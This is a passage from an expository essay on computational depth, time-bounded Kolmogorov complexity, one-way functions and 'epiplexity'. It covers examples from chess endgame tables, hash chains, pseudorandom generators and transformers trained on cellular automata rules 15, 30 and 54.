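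The depth falls as the time limit grows. Once the limit allows the months of work that Guo's servers did, the generator can finish in time and the depth is at most 8 million bits. For any string, the depth is zero once the limit reaches the running time of the shortest program, because K^t then equals K. The depth of a smaller table falls at a shorter limit. De Man generated the ending of four knights against two rooks, about 25 gigabytes of files, in 5 hours and 40 minutes on his own computer.

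Guo's months of computation are not long by the standards of complexity theory. If each of the 560 threads ran a few billion steps per second for four months, the total was about 10¹⁹ steps, compared with about 10¹⁴ to copy the files one bit at a time. A limit of |x|¹·⁴ steps would therefore give the generator enough time to finish. Complexity theorists usually allow any fixed power of |x|, so by their standard the table is shallow as a string to be printed in full.

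But a chess player needs only one entry, and needs it quickly. Antunes and colleagues define a version of K^t for this case. The description consists of a program p and a stored string r, and the machine can jump to any position in r. Given a number i, the program must return bit i of x within t steps, and the complexity is the smallest possible |p| + |r|. Lichess answers queries in much the same way. Its server uses an index to find the right compressed block and decompresses only as much of it as it needs. A limit of a few seconds per entry rules out running the generator. A search from the position itself would settle many easy endings in that time, but probably not one that lasts 1,034 half-moves.

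This version of depth also bears on how useful a table can be. Antunes and colleagues call an infinite table of yes-or-no answers shallow if, for some fixed k and all but finitely many N, its first N entries have a depth of at most (log N)ᵏ bits when the limit is (log N)ᵏ steps per entry. They prove that if a fast algorithm can solve a decidable problem by looking up entries in a shallow table, then circuits of polynomial size can solve the problem without the table. A modest amount of stored advice for each input length could therefore replace the table.

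### Steps and bits

Logical depth and computational depth can both be read from one curve, which shows the length of the shortest program for x at each time limit. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* traces the idea of studying this curve to Kolmogorov. Logical depth is the number of steps needed when s surplus bits are allowed, and computational depth is the number of surplus bits needed when t steps are allowed. With 8 million surplus bits, the logical depth of the seven-piece table is at most the length of Guo's computation. With 147 trillion, it is at most the time needed to copy the files.

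Antunes, Matos and colleagues find in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2018) that the two measures agree about as closely as Bennett's own two definitions of logical depth. They also show that both are cases of randomness deficiency, which measures how untypical x is under a given probability distribution. An observer with t steps might give x the probability 2^(−K^t(x)), while an observer with unlimited time gives it about 2^(−K(x)). The computational depth is the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. At a depth of 30 bits, the unlimited observer's probability is about a billion times higher, because that observer has time to find a pattern that the other misses.

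For infinite sequences, the two measures define the same class. *Relativized depth* (2021) defines the strongly deep sequences of the previous section as those for which K^t − K grows without bound for every computable time limit t.

Computational depth, like logical depth, has to be stated with a second number, in this case the time limit. The table has a depth of perhaps 147 trillion bits at one limit and less than 8 million at another. Bits are easier to calculate with than running times, because program lengths add when programs are joined and 2^(−K) behaves like a probability. The results below rely on these properties.

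### How many strings are deep

Nobody can prove that the chess table is deep, but Antunes and colleagues use a counting argument to prove that deep strings exist. For any ε between 0 and 1, at least 2^(εn) strings of length n have a computational depth of at least (1 − ε)n − c log n at a limit of 2ⁿ steps, where the constant c is the same for all n and ε.

In this example, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹ programs of up to 998 bits. If we run each of them for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and cross out every 1,000-bit string that any of them prints, at least half of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings are left. Each of these has a K^t of at least 999 bits at this time limit.

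We now put the remaining strings in alphabetical order and keep the first 2¹⁰⁰. A short program can repeat this procedure, so it can produce any of these strings from n and the string's place on the list, which takes 100 bits. Each string's K is therefore at most about 100 bits plus a logarithmic term, and its depth is at least 999 − 100 = 899 bits, less that term.

The procedure takes up to about 2¹⁹⁹⁹ steps. If the time limit is somewhat higher than that, the short program finishes in time and almost all of the depth disappears. The strings are also rare, at one in 2⁹⁰⁰. They can't be much more common than that, because a 1,000-bit string can have a depth of 900 bits only if its K is about 100, and there are few programs that short.

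### Deep inputs and average running time

Many algorithms are slow on a few inputs and fast on nearly all those that people give them. To say that an algorithm is fast on average, one has to choose a probability distribution over inputs. The time-bounded universal distribution gives each input x the weight 2^(−K^t(x)), so an input is likely if a short program prints it within the limit. By a criterion of Levin's, an algorithm with running time T(x) is polynomial on average if, for some ε > 0, the sum

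Σ T(x)^ε / |x| · 2^(−K^t(x))

over all inputs is finite. The power ε keeps the criterion from depending on whether, say, one squares the running time.

Antunes and colleagues prove that an algorithm is polynomial on average in this sense exactly when

T(x) ≤ 2^(O(depth^t(x) + log |x|)).

In words, the running time is at most exponential in the depth of the input, apart from a factor polynomial in its length.

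To prove one direction, suppose the algorithm takes 2^(K^t(x) − K(x)) steps on x. Multiplying this by the weight 2^(−K^t(x)) gives 2^(−K(x)), and the sum of these values over all x is at most 1 because programs are self-delimiting. The power ε absorbs constants in the exponent and polynomial factors.

For the other direction, take the inputs of length n on which the algorithm needs about 2ⁱ steps and for which K^t is j. If there are about 2ʳ of them, a program can compute any input in the group from its position there, so the input's K is at most r + O(log n). Up to a polynomial factor, the group adds 2^(εi + r − j) to the sum. The sum is finite, so εi is at most j − r + O(log n), which is at most the depth of each input in the group plus O(log n).

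An algorithm of this kind can therefore be slow only on deep inputs. Deep inputs are unlikely because, by the same cancellation, all inputs with a depth of at least d bits have a total weight of at most 2⁻ᵈ. The algorithm might take a billion times as long on an input with a depth of 30 bits as on a shallow one, but inputs at least that deep have a total weight of less than one billionth.

The result extends to other distributions because, for any distribution whose probabilities a program can calculate in somewhat less than t steps, the universal distribution gives each input at least a fixed fraction of that probability. An algorithm that meets the bound for every polynomial limit is therefore fast on average for all distributions that programs can compute in polynomial time. Antunes and colleagues prove a converse under the stronger assumption that the algorithm is fast on average for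 every distribution from which a program can quickly draw samples, even if no program can quickly calculate the probabilities. The two classes of distributions probably differ, which leaves a gap between the result and its converse.

Without a time limit, depth is zero for every input, and the bound reduces to a polynomial in the input's length. Li and Vitányi had already proved this case, in which an algorithm that is fast on average over the unlimited universal distribution is fast on every input.

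### Finding solutions of low depth

Depth also bounds the cost of a search. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find*, consider a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables. A witness is a choice of values that makes the formula true. If some witness has a depth of d bits given the formula, at a limit of t steps, then a randomised algorithm finds a witness in about 2ᵈ attempts, up to a factor polynomial in t and n. The algorithm needs no insight into the formula:

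1. Guess a length m.
2. Write a random program of at most m bits and run it for t steps with the formula as input.
3. Check whether the output makes the formula true. If not, start again.

To see why this works, let m be the K^t of the low-depth witness given the formula, and let A be the set of all witnesses that programs of up to m bits can print within the limit. A program can list A, so the low-depth witness can be described by its place on that list. Its K given the formula is m − d, so A must have at least about 2^(m − d) members. Each member has its own program, and there are only about 2ᵐ programs of up to m bits. A random one therefore prints a witness within the limit with a probability of about 2⁻ᵈ. With d = 20, the search takes around a million attempts, times the polynomial factor.

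Factoring is an example of a search that this algorithm probably can't do. Suppose the formula requires two unknown numbers greater than 1 to multiply to a given product of two large primes. The solution's K given the formula is a constant, as with the two primes in the first section. If there is no fast way to factor, its K^t is large, and almost all of it is depth.

The converse holds if good pseudorandom generators exist. These are fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that passes for random. Suppose a randomised algorithm finds a witness in polynomial time. If the generator's output replaces the algorithm's coin tosses, a seed of a few times log n bits is enough to describe a witness that a fast program can print, so that witness has low depth. Under this assumption, the formulas that fast randomised algorithms can solve are exactly those with a witness of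 logarithmic depth.

### Can a fast process add computational depth?

A counterpart of Bennett's slow growth law is harder to prove for K^t − K. A fast function f that turns x into y can raise K^t by at most a constant, if the time limit for y is slightly higher. But if f discards most of x, K may fall much more than K^t, which could make y much deeper than x.

*Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* rules this out on the assumption that good pseudorandom generators exist. If x has length n, then for every polynomial limit t there is a larger polynomial limit t′ with

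depth^t′(f(x)) ≤ depth^t(x) + O(log n).

If f discards a lot of information, many inputs lead to the same y, so y has many fast programs. Among all programs of up to K^t(x) bits, the share that leads to y is at least about 2^(−(depth^t(x) + K(y))). A random list of somewhat more than 2^(depth^t(x) + K(y)) programs will almost certainly contain one that leads to y, and its position on the list takes depth^t(x) + K(y) + O(log n) bits to specify. The pseudorandom generator turns a seed of O(log n) bits into a list that works equally well. The seed and the position form a short, fast description of y, so y's K^t exceeds its K by at most the depth of x plus a logarithmic term.

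The generator in this proof exists if some problems that take 2ⁿ steps also need exponential memory. Most complexity theorists find such assumptions believable, but nobody has proved them. The law needs some assumption of this kind, because it would fail if BPP equalled EXP, meaning that randomised algorithms could solve in polynomial time every problem that takes exponential time. Let y be the first string of length n whose K^t is at least n. Its K is only of the order of log n, so it is almost as deep as a string of its length can be. Finding y takes exponential time, so if BPP equalled EXP, a fast algorithm could find it using random coin tosses. That fast process would turn shallow coin tosses into a deep string, which the law rules out. Hardly anyone believes that BPP equals EXP, but no one has refuted it.

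Under the same assumption about generators, the depth of y is at most the depth of x plus the depth of y given x, again with a logarithmic term and a larger polynomial time limit. A process therefore cannot produce something very deep in a few stages if its intermediate results and steps are all shallow.

Other definitions give laws that need no assumption, but they have drawbacks. Antunes and colleagues also study distinguishing depth, which is the length of the shortest fast program that prints x minus the length of the shortest fast program that only recognises x. A fast one-to-one function whose outputs are not drastically shorter than its inputs can raise this depth by at most a constant. But distinguishing depth might be negligible for every string, although this is unlikely because it would imply a fast method of factoring.

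In *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings*, Moser treats all these notions as comparisons between two classes of observers and calls a sequence deep if the second class can always extract more from it than the first. He describes K^t − K as only half polynomial because it compares observers with a time limit to one with none. His own version uses compressors that must work in polynomial time and whose programs can only extend their output as they read more input. This version satisfies a slow growth law, and he proves without unproven assumptions that deep sequences exist. The table that records which strings are incompressible is deep by this measure, while a sequence of coin tosses is shallow.

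## Pseudorandom strings and hash chains: output that looks new but teaches nothing

K^t limits how long a program may run, but not how long it takes to find that program. A string can therefore have a low K^t because of a short, fast program that nobody can find. For example, someone with the key can describe an encrypted file about as briefly as the original file, while everyone else has to treat it as noise. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to find short descriptions, or even to recognise that they exist.

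### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to undo. A program can compute f(x) in polynomial time, but any fast randomised algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. "Negligible" means the chance eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c as the input length n grows. Multiplying two large primes is one candidate. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) mentions others based on discrete logarithms and lattices, and notes that a quantum computer could undo many of the classic candidates, including multiplication. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

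A pseudorandom generator G stretches a random seed s of k bits into n bits. Let D be a test that reads n bits and answers 0 or 1, and let u be n truly random bits. G is pseudorandom if, for every test D that runs in polynomial time,

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| ≤ ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible. The test may run for much longer than the generator does. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that an equivalent condition is that no fast algorithm can guess the next bit of the output noticeably better than a coin toss. Any fast program that uses random bits can also serve as a test. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If it ran noticeably slower on the generator's bits than on random ones, timing it would expose the generator.

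Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, so everything below that depends on generators rests on the same unproven assumption.

### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

One practical generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. The numerical computing library JAX produces its random numbers this way. With a 128-bit seed and a cipher that outputs 128 bits at a time, 7,813 encryptions produce a million bits in a fraction of a second.

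A program for such a string needs the seed, the code of the cipher and the length of the output. The string's K is therefore at most 128 bits plus a constant, and its K^t has about the same upper bound for any time limit t long enough to run the encryptions. The string has almost no computational depth. It is also shallow in Bennett's sense, because this fast program is nearly incompressible for a typical seed.

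An observer without the seed would need about ten trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, even at a billion billion per second. If the cipher is secure, no other method is fast enough to help, and the observer can do little better than store all million bits. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, there is a fast way to sample N-bit strings that all have fast programs of about √N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding one even as short as N/2 bits. For a million bits, that would mean a program of about 1,000 bits exists, but nobody can find one of 500,000. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could build the shortest fast program bit by bit.

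Stretching the seed therefore raises K^t by at most a constant, but it increases the number of bits any real observer has to store from 128 to a million.

### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues measure this increase using the best fast model of the data. A model here is a program P that can compute the probability P(x) it assigns to any n-bit string x and can draw random strings with those probabilities, each within T(n) steps. The model lets us encode x in about log 1/P(x) bits, so likely strings get short codes. The model and the code together fully describe the data.

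Let X be a random source of n-bit strings. Among all models within the time limit, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where E stands for the average over the source. If several models tie, the shortest one counts. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the source, and the average length of the code is its time-bounded entropy:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

Suppose the source is a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten. A model that treats all strings as equally likely is very short, but its codes are a million bits long. Adding the bias makes the model a few bits longer and shortens the average code to about 469,000 bits. The source therefore has a time-bounded entropy of about 469,000 bits, and its epiplexity is only the length of a small program. A million tosses of a fair coin have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits and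 an equally small epiplexity.

The definition uses a source because it would fail for a single fixed string. A model could contain the string's shortest fast program and assign the string probability 1. The time-bounded entropy would then be zero and the epiplexity about K^t(x), even if no one could find the program. A random seed prevents this because no single model can contain the right seed for every output.

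An older measure called sophistication does apply to single strings. It splits a nearly shortest description of x into a program and an input, requires the program to halt on every input, and counts only the program's length. Finzi and colleagues show that if one replaces K with K^t, this length is a constant for every string, however much structure the string has. The program can always be a universal machine with a built-in timer, which halts on every input, and its input can be the string's shortest fast program.

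This restriction to sources matters for a closed program, which has no random seed. To an observer who can read the program, its output is a single fixed string. We can speak of the output's time-bounded entropy only if we treat as random whatever the observer doesn't know, such as a fixed seed in the code.

### How a deterministic function creates a million bits of noise

For a generator that stretches k bits into n, and for observers with any polynomial time limit, Finzi and colleagues prove that

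H(G(s)) ≥ n − 2 − nε(k) and S(G(s)) ≤ c + nε(k),

where c is a constant. The time-bounded entropy of the output is nearly as high as it can be, and there is almost no epiplexity.

The proof turns any good model into a test. For a fast model P and a number j between 1 and n, a string passes test j if its code under P is at most n − j bits long.

1. A string that passes has a probability of at least 2^(−(n − j)) under P. Since all probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(n − j) strings can pass, and a truly random string does so with a probability of at most 2^(−j).
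2. The test is fast because P is fast. The generator's output can therefore pass at most ε(k) more often than a random string.
3. The average number of bits that P saves is at most the sum of these probabilities over all j, which is at most 1 + nε(k).

No fast model can therefore shorten the average code by more than about one bit. The model that treats all strings as equally likely gives a total description of n bits plus a constant, so the best total cannot be higher. The code takes up nearly all of those bits, so the epiplexity, which is the length of the model, is at most a constant.

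P may be as long as the data, and nobody has to know how to find it. The proof therefore needs a generator whose output passes even tests with built-in advice of polynomial length, which is somewhat more than the usual definition requires.

The seed has a time-bounded entropy of at most k bits plus a constant. A deterministic function can therefore raise time-bounded entropy by at least n − k − nε(k) bits, less a constant. In the example, if no test has an advantage above one in a million, the increase is at least 999,871 bits, less the constant. The non-increase law for K rules out such a jump in K. The proof of that law has a counterpart for fast observers, but the counterpart limits the increase from a reversible function by the length of a fast program for its inverse. For K, it doesn't matter whether the limit uses the function or its inverse, because the two are equally complex, up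 to a constant.

Time-bounded entropy also depends on the order in which the data arrive. Let f be a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. An observer who sees a random x and then f(x) needs n bits for x and can then compute f(x). An observer who sees f(x) first also needs n bits for it, but cannot easily work out x. Finzi and colleagues prove that the total entropy is higher in the second order, by a margin that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. If the margin were smaller, a fast model could predict x from f(x) well enough that sampling from it would invert f more often than a one-way function allows. For Shannon entropy the total is the same in both orders, and for K it is the same up to a small error term. K^t also lacks this symmetry if one-way functions exist, a result that *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits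 to Longpré and Mocas.

An observer has nothing to learn from the noise a pseudorandom generator produces, however much of it there is. Proving that a source has high epiplexity is much harder than proving this. Finzi and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. That is a very small amount, and the proof doesn't identify a particular source. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments with trained models.

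Cryptographers already had measures that depend on the observer. One kind of pseudoentropy counts a source as having m bits if no fast test can distinguish it from a source with m bits of true entropy. Another kind measures how far fast programs can compress the source and still restore it. In 2020, Xu and colleagues introduced V-information, where V is a family of models that the observer can use. The V-entropy of some data is the average code length under the best model in V, and a clue's V-information about the data is how much the clue lowers that V-entropy. Processing a clue, such as by decrypting a message, can raise its V-information. But V-entropy ignores both the length of the best model and the time needed to find it. Epiplexity accounts for part of this, because a model's weights add to the length of the program unless the program can recreate them by training within the time limit.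 Pseudoentropy and V-entropy, like time-bounded entropy, measure only what remains unpredictable, while epiplexity measures what the observer's model has learned.

### A trillion hashes

Unlike the generator's output, which looks complex but is shallow, the output of a long hash chain is deep, yet it still contains nothing worth learning. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a value of fixed length, here 256 bits, that looks unrelated to the input. The chain starts with 256 zeros and applies the function repeatedly, each time to the previous result, for 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) rounds. The output is the last 4,096 values, or about a million bits. Computing it takes some 30 hours at ten million hashes per second, and extra processors don't help because each round needs the result of the one before.

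A short program can print this transcript by running the whole chain. A faster program, about 256 bits longer, stores the first of the 4,096 values and computes the others from it in less than a millisecond.

Whether this faster program counts under Bennett's definition depends on how far it can be compressed. Its stored value is one of the 2⁴⁰ values on the chain, so a position of at most 40 bits is enough to determine it. The program can therefore be compressed by at least 256 − 40 = 216 bits, up to a constant. If the hash function has no shortcut, the transcript is about 2⁴⁰ steps deep, but only at significance levels up to about 216 bits. Somewhat above that level, and certainly by about 256 bits plus a constant, the stored value counts as a plausible starting point and the depth falls to a few thousand rounds.

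Nobody has proved that a hash function has no shortcut. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett relies on a similar assumption about cryptography when he argues that a small memory can produce great depth. The hash chain needs very little memory because it keeps only the current value, a counter and the transcript.

The transcript saves 30 hours for anyone who wants exactly these values, but there is no evident reason to want them. They don't help anyone compute a different chain or undo the hash function. The only regularity in them is that each value is the hash of the one before, which is also true of the first 4,096 values of the chain, and those take less than a millisecond to compute. An observer with one hour of computing time can describe the transcript using the code of the hash function and at most about 256 further bits, which look random, so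 the 30 hours have added no more than that for this observer.

Like Bennett's constructed string, the transcript is deep but not useful. In the chess table, by contrast, storing one intermediate result would not replace months of work. Designers of proofs of space, in which a computer shows that it is setting aside storage, need outputs that are hard to compress. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) uses functions that take T steps to compute and whose output has high K^t, even given the input, for time limits t far below T. The hash transcript would be a poor choice because its owner could keep 256 of the million bits, delete the others and restore them in a millisecond.

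### One-way functions and the difficulty of computing K^t

A fast way to compute K^t for every string would let us distinguish any generator's outputs from random strings, since the outputs have a low K^t and nearly all random strings have a high one. Liu and Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every fast randomised algorithm gives the wrong value for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit of at least (1 + δ)n steps, where δ is any positive constant.

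The difficulty concerns a small share of strings. Guessing that every 1,024-bit string has a time-limited complexity of 1,024 bits is correct to within about 20 bits for all but roughly one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that did only slightly better than this kind of guess could be used to break one-way functions.

One direction of the proof uses a function built from K^t. Its input is a number ℓ and a string slightly longer than n bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program prints. Anyone who could invert this function could find K^t(z) by trying each ℓ in turn and looking for an input that produces ℓ and z. The smallest ℓ that works is K^t(z).

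An algorithm that undoes the function on nearly all of its outputs can fail more often on random strings z, because random programs don't print all strings equally often. Its failure rate rises by at most a factor of order n, because every n-bit string has a program of at most n bits plus a constant, so the function produces it at least about 1/n times as often as coin tosses would. This gives a function that is somewhat hard to undo, which a standard method of Yao's turns into a fully one-way function.

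The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. An algorithm that computes K^t for most strings could still fail on every output of an ordinary generator, because those outputs are extremely rare among all strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that lengthens its seed by only a few times log n bits and loses at most that many bits of entropy. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with a low error rate must compute K^t correctly for many of them, which would distinguish them from random strings.

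Several later results extend the theorem. *Hardness of KT Characterizes Parallel Cryptography* shows that a related measure, KT, is hard to compute on average exactly when there are one-way functions computable in constant parallel time. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) gives a quantum version, which links one-way puzzles, a quantum counterpart of one-way functions, to the difficulty of estimating a quantum form of K^t. The link is proven for a time limit of about 2^(n/2) steps, but for a polynomial limit it depends on a conjecture.

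Liu and Pass (2021), in *On One-way Functions from NP-Complete Problems*, consider K^t(x|z), where the program may read a string z that doesn't count toward its length. Deciding whether this quantity is below a given number is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm that always decided correctly could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The problem is also hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. These results don't yet derive cryptography from the assumption that P differs from NP, because a problem can be hard for a few inputs and easy for nearly all others.

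Much recent work tries to close this gap between worst-case and average difficulty. One result restricts the problem to strings whose computational depth is at most O(log n). One-way functions exist exactly when every fast algorithm fails to tell high K^t from low K^t on at least some of these strings. No program can decide which strings meet this depth limit, so Liu and Pass (2025), in *Hardness Along the Boundary*, instead use the task of telling strings that are random for a given time limit from strings that fall just short. For strings of a million bits, the second group has a K^t roughly between 999,980 and 999,998. This version needed a strong assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, which they weaken to a standard one in *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*.

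Without the restriction to nearly random strings, worst-case difficulty is so far known to give less. In *Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu, Mazor and Pass (2026) assume that it is hard to tell low K^t from high K^t when there is a gap between the two. With a further assumption about removing randomness, they obtain generators that work for some distribution of seeds, but it may be impossible to sample that distribution efficiently. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that extends NP. They prove that worst-case difficulty there implies average-case difficulty if and only if fast algorithms for a coarse K^t-type problem can be converted into fast algorithms for a finer one.

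Researchers do not yet know whether the worst-case difficulty of computing K^t alone implies that one-way functions exist. If it does, and if computing K^t is NP-complete, then pseudorandom strings would exist as long as fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

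## Cellular automata: separating learnable structure from noise

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, following one fixed rule about neighbouring cells. In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automata, the grid is a single row and each cell is 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so every rule is eight bits long and there are 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram numbered the rules by reading the eight bits as a binary number, and sorted their behaviour into four classes, from patterns that die out to complex ones.

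The pseudorandom generator and the hash chain of the previous section produce nothing that an observer could learn to predict. Some cellular automata produce learnable structure, while others with equally long rules and the same running time do not.

### Three rules of eight bits

Finzi and colleagues compare rules 15, 30 and 54:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
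- Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1.
- Under rule 54, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: the cell itself is 1, or at least one of its two neighbours is 1.

Rules 30 and 54 thus use the same formula and differ only in which cell stands alone in it.

The experiment starts with a random row of 64 cells and runs the rule for 1,000 steps to get past any unusual early behaviour. A model receives the resulting row as input and has to predict the row 48 steps later. The models are small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The measurements cover 100 million tokens of output.

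To an observer with unlimited time, all three tasks are equally trivial. The input determines the output, so the output's entropy given the input is zero, and its Kolmogorov complexity given the input is a small constant. The output isn't deep relative to the input either, since computing it takes only 3,072 cell updates (48 steps on 64 cells).

But the trained models differ sharply. Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out, and if the ends of the row are joined, the output is the input shifted by 48 places. The models learned this almost at once, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, training made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was near zero, as with a pseudorandom generator. Under rule 54, the loss (the average number of bits needed to encode a token with the model's predictions) kept falling slowly during training. The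 models ended with medium time-bounded entropy and much more epiplexity than for the other two rules. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a model can learn some of these regularities without being able to predict every cell.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Epiplexity is the length of the best model within a computing budget. Nobody can search through all programs for that model, so Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's weights would greatly overstate the length, because a large network may have learned very little. They instead count the bits needed to describe the training that produced the weights.

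The simpler of their two methods is the prequential estimate. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of training data using the network's predictions, and both then train on that batch. They repeat this with every batch, so the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network. The total message length is the sum of the losses along the way. Subtracting the length of the same data when encoded with the finished network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

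|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

where Zᵢ is batch i, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

The losses in this example are invented. They are in bits per token, averaged over blocks of 10 million tokens.

| | Easy data | Noise | Partly predictable data |
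|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Second block | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Third block | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Fourth block | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Estimated epiplexity | 0.5 million bits | 0 | 5 million bits |

For the partly predictable data, the whole message takes 29 million bits. The finished network would encode the same 40 million tokens in 24 million bits, which leaves 5 million for the network. If the test data are 100 million further tokens, their time-bounded entropy is about 60 million bits. The easy data have the lowest final loss but little epiplexity, because there was little to learn.

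The prequential estimate is not rigorous. The subtraction relies on the symmetry of information, by which the K of the network equals the K of the data and network together minus the K of the data given the network, up to a small error. But each message length is only an upper bound on the corresponding K, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on the K of the network. Even the symmetry argument shows only that a program of about this length exists, not that it runs within the time limit, and K^t lacks this symmetry if one-way functions exist.

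The second method, the requential estimate, avoids both problems by constructing an actual code for the network. It uses a teacher network, usually trained on the real data, and a student network that trains only on samples from the teacher. The sender has to convey these samples but can choose any that are typical of the teacher. Sender and receiver can both draw the same long list of candidates from the student, and the sender then transmits the position of a suitable one. The closer the student's predictions are to the teacher's, the shorter this number is. The cost per step is about

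KL + log(1 + KL) + 4 bits,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples with the student's predictions instead of the teacher's own. Suppose the teacher predicts heads with a probability of 0.9 and the student with 0.8. The divergence is then about 0.053 bits per toss. Conveying a typical batch of 10,000 tosses takes about 540 bits, while encoding one particular batch with the student's predictions would take about 5,200. The sum of these costs over all steps is the length of a program that rebuilds the student in a known time.

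Finzi and colleagues compare prequential and requential estimates on four groups of datasets: cellular automata, two kinds of task with hidden information, and natural data. The prequential estimate is usually several times larger, but the two correlate well, especially within each group. This is plausible because the prequential estimate approximates a requential one in which the teacher never changes and already matches the data. The correlation may not hold for other data or training methods. The requential method also requires more computation. *Requential Coding* (2026) estimates that it takes about 2.33 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training when teacher and student have the same design, and Finzi and colleagues report that it takes two to ten times as long in practice.

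Both methods measure what a particular kind of network learns, which can differ greatly from epiplexity as defined. The definition allows any program within the time limit. Applying an eight-bit rule 48 times takes no more computation than running even a small transformer on the same row, so the best program for rule 30 or rule 54 is just the rule and a loop. Taken literally, the definition gives all three rules almost no epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy at time limits like these. The transformers don't learn that program because they have at most nine layers to compute 48 steps, and because training does not find every program a network could represent. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed design as a source of error but expect large differences between datasets to remain.

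*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) shows how much a model's design can affect its performance on automata it has not seen before. A standard eight-layer transformer with 6.58 million parameters scored 52.7, while a model with only 3,800 parameters scored 100 because its design builds in the fact that each cell depends on nearby ones. An estimate of epiplexity for a cellular automaton therefore needs to name the learner as well as the computing budget.

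### When the learner needs more program than the generator

A model that predicts data may have to do more than the program that generated it. Finzi and colleagues take an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story, a reader has to work out who did it from the clues. The novelist could have chosen the murderer first and written the clues to fit.

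In one experiment, a generator draws a random row of 32 cells, applies rule 30 for four steps, and deletes the first h cells of the starting row. The model sees the remaining cells and has to predict the final row. With no cells hidden, it only needs to apply the rule. With five hidden, there are 32 possible starting rows. One way to predict the final row is a procedure that the generator doesn't contain: apply the rule to all 32 candidates and discard each one when it conflicts with a cell of the final row that has already appeared.

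With h hidden cells, the total loss per row settled at h bits, the lowest possible value because the hidden cells are random. The computing needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as expected if the network were in effect trying all 2ʰ candidates. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h.

A second experiment uses a task that doesn't require an exponential search. The data are sequences built from eight symbols, in which the probability of each next symbol depends on the current one. Each sequence follows a table of these probabilities, from which the generator has removed the entries for h of the symbols. The model only has to look up the probabilities if the table is complete, and only has to estimate them from the sequence so far if the whole table is missing. When only some entries are missing, the best predictions require both methods. The final losses matched those of a model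 that uses both, and epiplexity was higher than when the table was complete or entirely missing.

Under the non-increase law, a program's length limits how much it can raise K. Finzi and colleagues think epiplexity probably has no such limit, even if the observer has more time than the generator took, but they haven't proved this. No one has proved that any simple process creates a large amount of epiplexity, either. For strings of a million bits, the log n lower bound from the previous section is only about 20 bits, up to a constant factor.

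The proof of that bound uses sources that print a random x followed by F(x), where F is a pseudorandom function with a fixed secret key of m bits. A model that contains the key predicts F(x) perfectly, but any fixed model can do well for only a negligible share of keys. There are so few models of up to log m bits that, for some key, all of them fail, and the best model for that key's source must therefore be longer. The argument doesn't extend to much longer models because "negligible" only means smaller than any fixed power of 1/m, and the number of models doubles with each extra bit. The longer model may also just store the key, which few people would call structure.

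### How a larger budget can reduce structure

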